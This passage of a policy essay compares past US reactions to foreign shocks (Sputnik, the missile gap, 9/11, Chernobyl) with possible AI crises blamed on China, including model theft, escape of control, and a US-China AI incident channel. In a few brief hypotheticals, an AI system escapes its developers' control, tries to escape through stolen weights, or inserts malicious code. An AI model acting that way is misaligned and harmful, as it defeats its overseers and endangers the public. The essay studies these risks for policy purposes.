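Bush used alarm as a sitting president, though not consistently. In October 2001 he was careful about saying who had sent the anthrax letters, but by January 2003, when he had a war to justify, he was much less careful about Saddam Hussein. Public fear was probably greater in the first weeks after the attacks, so it cannot easily explain the change.

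Eisenhower's restraint had limits. The defense analyst William Hartung, who thought the missile gap was a better comparison for the 2021 test than Sputnik, points out that Eisenhower's administration eventually increased missile production too. Austin had an easier task when he promised in 2021 to meet the Chinese challenge with "confidence and resolve, not panic and pessimism," because he faced no opponent who had built a presidential campaign around the test.

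### How much ten cases can support

The ten cases are interrelated. The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap were all part of the US-Soviet rivalry, and the missile gap grew directly out of the fear of Soviet rockets. The anthrax letters frightened people more because they followed the hijackings, and the Iraq War is hard to imagine without September 11. The same officials, agencies and habits of thought often carried over from one case to the next.

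Six of the cases led to a substantial acceleration of technology, not counting Iraq, where the main response was a war. Suppose some factor has no effect on acceleration and appears in half of all shocks. If the six cases were independent, the chance of finding it in all of them would be 1 in 64. But if the three early Cold War cases count as one, and the hijackings and anthrax letters as another, only three independent cases remain and the chance is 1 in 8, so a pattern that looks convincing across six cases could easily be a coincidence.

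More research on famous panics would not solve this problem. Cramer's *National security panics* compares American panics about the Soviet Union that peaked in 1950, 1960 and 1980, and Cramer's later book of the same title adds the fear of Iraqi weapons. The 1980 panic adds a new case, but it involves the same rivalry, and a study of panics leaves out the shocks that did not cause one.

Chernobyl is the only clear case of caution, so almost any feature unique to it could seem to explain the difference. Comparing how Western countries responded to the accident is more informative, because they were all reacting to the same event. A few cases can also be enough to disprove a universal rule. Japan accelerated without an enemy, which disproves the idea that acceleration requires one.

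## What would carry over to an AI crisis blamed on a foreign rival

No AI event has yet had consequences on the scale of Sputnik or September 11, so any forecast has to draw on the history of other technologies. The four hypothetical crises below each resemble an earlier episode closely enough to suggest what Washington would do first, but not how far it would go.

### A sudden Chinese lead

Suppose a Chinese company released a model that was plainly better than any American one. Judging by Sputnik, officials would be more alarmed than the public, Congress would spend money and reorganize agencies, and many people would overestimate how far ahead China was. But not much would happen if the reaction were like the one to China's hypersonic test in 2021. Which precedent is the better guide depends on what is holding American AI back at the time. Alarmed officials can't quickly produce more chips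 or electricity, but they could remove a legal restriction within weeks.

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). A real Chinese lead would make their argument much harder to resist. After Sputnik the government mostly created programs, because hardly anyone else would pay for rockets. Companies already pay for most AI development, so a Chinese lead would be more likely to bring looser rules at home and tighter limits on selling chips to China than new programs.

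### An attack blamed on China

Suppose hackers used AI to shut down hospitals in several states, and officials suspected China. Agencies would probably ask for more information, as they did after September 11, when Congress took 45 days to expand surveillance. This time they might also ask for records of what people ask AI models to do.

The anthrax letters suggest that the first suspicion could be wrong, and technical evidence could similarly mislead investigators. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But many Chinese models are free to download, so finding one behind an attack would reveal little about who used it. The Ames strain was weak evidence for the same reason. Conversely, the hackers whom Anthropic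 linked to the Chinese state in 2025 were using an American model.

How long the mistaken blame lasted would depend on how the attackers ran their model. If they used a company's servers, the company might identify them from its logs within days. If they ran a downloaded model on their own computers, the investigation could take as long as the anthrax case. Biodefense funding had grown several times over before the FBI settled on an American suspect in that case.

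### A stolen model

After Klaus Fuchs confessed, the American government scrutinized its own scientists more harshly and hurried toward the hydrogen bomb. Similar reactions seem likely if China obtains a copy of an American company's best unreleased model. If the China Initiative is a guide, suspicion would fall on scientists of Chinese descent even if the thieves were hackers with no inside help.

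The theft of an AI model would matter much sooner than the theft of atomic secrets exposed in 1950 did. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets bomb designs, but they still had to make the plutonium. A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model as soon as they have enough chips. The pressure to regain the lead would therefore be intense. But if a laboratory built a better model without fixing its security, that model could be stolen too.

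Safety rules and competition with China conflict least in this scenario. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that California's AI safety law makes large developers report how they protect unreleased weights. Those protections would help against both Chinese spies and an AI system trying to escape.

### A loss of control at a Chinese laboratory

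If a model at a Chinese company escaped its developers' control and did serious damage, the closest precedent would be Chernobyl, which was also a rival's accident. After the 1986 accident, caution was strongest where organized opponents had a remedy ready and utilities had little need for new reactors. AI also has organized critics, and some members of Congress already have bills. But demand for AI is growing quickly, so American companies would lose a lot by stopping.

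They would also have a weaker technical defense than the nuclear industry had. Most Western reactors could not fail in quite the way Chernobyl's did, but American and Chinese laboratories train similar models by similar methods. Their position is closer to that of the N Reactor at Hanford, which shared some design features with Chernobyl's reactors.

AI companies might be in a stronger political position, though. They could argue that a careless rival makes it more urgent for a careful country to develop the technology first. Nuclear power offered no such argument, because a country gained nothing by finishing its reactors before the Soviets finished theirs. A Chinese accident could therefore speed up American AI development.

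Other countries might also never find out. Fallout revealed the Chernobyl accident abroad, but a failure confined to a Chinese data center might leave no trace elsewhere, so much would depend on what Beijing chose to tell Washington.

### What the two governments have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China took the first steps toward institutions for handling their mutual vulnerabilities, and Washington eased some controls on AI chips, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip controls were not part of the talks.

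After President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," after Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

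Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the U.S.-China channel. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned.

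Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed AI should not be able to launch major military actions without a human involved. Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). On the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for coordination to keep it under human control. China's account of the meeting described no specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

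The channel is still an improvement on 1986, when governments did not agree to report nuclear accidents until after Chernobyl. It would be most useful if Beijing wanted to warn Washington or prevent a misunderstanding, and much less useful if Beijing wanted to hide an accident. A denial over a hotline would probably be no more convincing than one from the foreign ministry.

### What would probably recur

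Washington would probably act before it knew for certain who was responsible, because officials who wait for proof take the blame if a second attack follows. This is as true for AI as it was for anthrax. Members of Congress would also turn to bills they already had. Some of these now would limit state laws or Chinese access to chips, while others would require a shutdown switch or impose a pause, so the nature of the shock would affect whose bills moved first.

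Secrecy could make mistakes even harder to correct than in earlier cases. In 1960 the Air Force, the CIA and the president all had secrets, but they worked for the same government. In an AI crisis much of the evidence would belong to companies, which have commercial reasons to withhold it. An intelligence agency might then classify its own conclusions. A senator who doubted the official account would have to obtain information from both the company and the agency.

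People who disagreed would be easy to discredit, as the Army was during the missile gap. Most people who know how the best AI models work are employed by or own shares in a company that builds them, and many others have worked with Chinese colleagues. Opponents could question the motives of the first group and the loyalty of the second. After what happened to Oppenheimer and to scientists investigated under the China Initiative, some experts might keep quiet.

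### What would be different

Private companies would have more influence than they did in the Cold War. Contractors lobbied then too, but the government decided how many missiles to buy. AI companies can decide how fast to build, and they cite China in arguments about regulation. In a 2025 submission that Abiri quotes, OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030." A government might be able to speed up AI development just by leaving these companies alone, but it would have to restrain them to slow it down.

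Outsiders can also measure some of what China can do. Anyone can download and test an AI model whose weights the developer has published, which was impossible with a Soviet missile. Such tests would quickly refute a claim that China was far behind, but they show only the minimum it can do, so they could not rule out that it was secretly ahead. The missile gap was a similar fear about what the Soviets might be hiding. The size of China's data centers, many of which satellites can see, would give a rough upper limit on its abilities, though a better training method could raise that limit.

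The other difference is that some of the people building AI want limits on it. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that when an industry warns that its own products could be catastrophic, that should end the debate over whether government should act. The hydrogen bomb is a discouraging precedent, since Truman overruled the scientists who best understood it. But those scientists were only advisers. AI executives control the laboratories, so they could slow down without a law if they trusted their competitors to do the same.

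### Mistaken races

In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl argue that experts have twice thought they were in a race and rushed when they did not need to. The two cases were the missile gap and the Manhattan Project, which many scientists joined because they feared a Nazi atomic bomb. Hitler had decided against a rapid program in June 1942, after his advisers told him a bomb would take three or four years. The American effort consumed 0.4 percent of national output in 1944, and it gave the Soviets secrets to steal.

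Belfield and Ruhl concede that the scientists were right to start in 1942, given what they knew. This makes the Nazi bomb a weaker warning than the missile gap, where the Army and Navy had a more accurate estimate at the time. The end of the Manhattan Project may be more instructive. Better intelligence may prevent a race from starting, but it seems to do little to stop one already under way. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States also kept building Minuteman missiles after the missile gap had disappeared.

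Two mistaken races do not show that most alarms are false. American intelligence underestimated Soviet progress on the first atomic bomb and again on missiles in the 1960s. Belfield and Ruhl do not say that every race is a mistake, and they advise collecting better evidence. Citing the engineer Missy Cummings, they add that AI progress is relatively easy to fake, so a rival could provoke an expensive response with a misleading demonstration. Open models have since made bluffing harder, but only about models that outsiders can test.

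### Can a foreign challenge do some good?

Bessent thinks the best defense against Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. He has a point about cyberattacks, because a better model may find a weakness before an attacker does. A lead helps less against theft, and it doesn't help at all if the model that gets out of control is American.

The broader case for welcoming a foreign challenge is that it can get useful things done. Sputnik broke a long deadlock over federal aid to education, and fear of Japan led to funding for advances in parallel computing. Many of these benefits came from spending on students and general research. Apollo, the program that was most purely a race, did little for the wider economy. A Chinese lead in AI would do the most good if Congress responded by funding work that companies neglect, such as graduate training and security, and much less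 if it simply removed rules so that companies could do more of what they were already doing.

Abiri thinks removing rules would not even secure a lead. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. If leads disappear that fast, a country could give up a rule for years for an advantage of a few months. This is a good argument, though it is based only on models that outsiders could test. His claim that regulation often helps innovation is weaker, because much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules.

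### The case for cooperation

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that rivals have more reason to call off a race when it is close. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but two runners who start side by side should agree to cancel the race.

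The arithmetic supports them up to a point. Let p be the chance that the United States wins, W the value of winning and L the harm of losing, and count a draw as zero. Racing beats a guaranteed draw only if

pW > (1 − p)L

With a 95 percent chance of winning, racing makes sense unless losing is more than 19 times as bad as winning is good. At even odds, it makes sense only if the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

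But no agreement guarantees a draw. Suppose there is a chance q that China cheats and wins, so the agreement is worth −qL. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, racing at even odds is worth −W and the agreement is worth −3qW, so the agreement is better only if the chance of successful cheating is below one in three. If winning and losing matter equally, any chance of successful cheating makes racing the better choice. The calculation leaves out the danger that a race ends in disaster for both countries, which would favor the agreement.

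The case for cooperation therefore depends heavily on verification. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory under American and Chinese control. They argue that each country would need to monitor only the very best models, which require large, conspicuous facilities. They cite the New START nuclear treaty, though its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Satellites can count data centers, as they once counted missile sites, but cannot show what computations the chips are running.

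Another objection is that a small lead in AI might grow by itself if better models help build the next ones. Goldstein and Salib reply that extra effort is worth least when the two sides are level, because the rival can match it. Their reply depends on each country being able to see what the other is doing. If one could pull ahead in secret, extra effort might be worth most when they are level.

### Would a crisis bring regulation?

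Alexander expects governments to overreact after a catastrophe. Even a small AI disaster, he writes, could affect the industry the way September 11 affected aviation, so modest rules now could prevent harsher ones later. He estimates that the main safety bills of 2025 would add about 1 percent to the cost of training a model, and the next round of demands perhaps another 1 percent. With that 2 percent added, a country with ten times its rival's computing power would still have the equivalent of about 9.8 times as much. The lead may be smaller now, but the same added cost would only reduce a lead of 1.5 times to about 1.47. A pause by only one country could reduce the lead much more.

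Alexander's prediction fits September 11 only in part. Congress tightened airport security, but it loosened the limits on surveillance more quickly. His examples are a faulty AI that puts malicious code into software and a terrorist group that makes a few people sick, and neither involves a foreign government. When a foreign government is to blame, politicians can restrict the rival instead of American companies. The hacking that Anthropic reported in 2025 led to no major federal law in the following weeks. A crisis seems most likely to bring regulation if the cause is clearly American, or if a Chinese accident persuades voters that the same thing could happen at home.

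### Safeguards

Independent estimates have a mixed record. The Army and Navy came closest on Soviet missiles, and the State Department's analysts were right to doubt Iraq's nuclear program. But these dissents were secret when they mattered most, so they did little to change the public debate. Publishing dissents would not have been enough, because the Air Force also dissented, and its predictions of hundreds of Soviet missiles would have drawn more attention than the Army's dissent. No agency dissented on the mobile laboratories Curveball described. Agencies would also need to publish how much direct evidence they had, which in 1957 and 2002 would have shown how little there was. This should be easier for AI than for missiles, because outsiders could repeat at least the tests on open models.

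Sunset clauses have worked best when critics already knew how the government was using a power. An AI emergency law should have a sunset clause, and so should any suspension of safety rules. Congress rarely thinks of a relaxed rule as an emergency measure, and the antitrust law it passed in 1984 with Japan in mind is still in force decades after the fear of Japanese computers faded.

Baird proposed in October 2026 that Congress create a bipartisan commission on AI, with six months to deliver its first report. Members would include leaders of congressional committees, former officials, AI developers, independent experts and people representing the public. They would consider what the government should be able to do, what developers owe the public, who should share information with whom, and which international agreements, including with China, are most urgent. Baird would require government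 safety reviews and independent reviewers inside the laboratories without waiting for the report.

She offers two precedents. After the Cold War, and years before September 11, a commission recommended that the intelligence agencies pay more attention to threats such as terrorism, but the agencies still failed to share what they knew about the hijackers. In 2002 a task force at the Markle Foundation, which she then ran, took six months to produce a plan for sharing intelligence. Much of the plan later became law, though she is judging her own work here.

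The Gaither committee reported within weeks of Sputnik, relied on missile estimates it could not check, and increased the alarm. The 9/11 Commission was far more careful, but it reported almost three years after the Patriot Act passed. A commission that starts after a shock will probably be either too hasty or too late. Baird's commission would start before a shock, and if it finished in time, Congress would have proposals ready that were not written in a panic.
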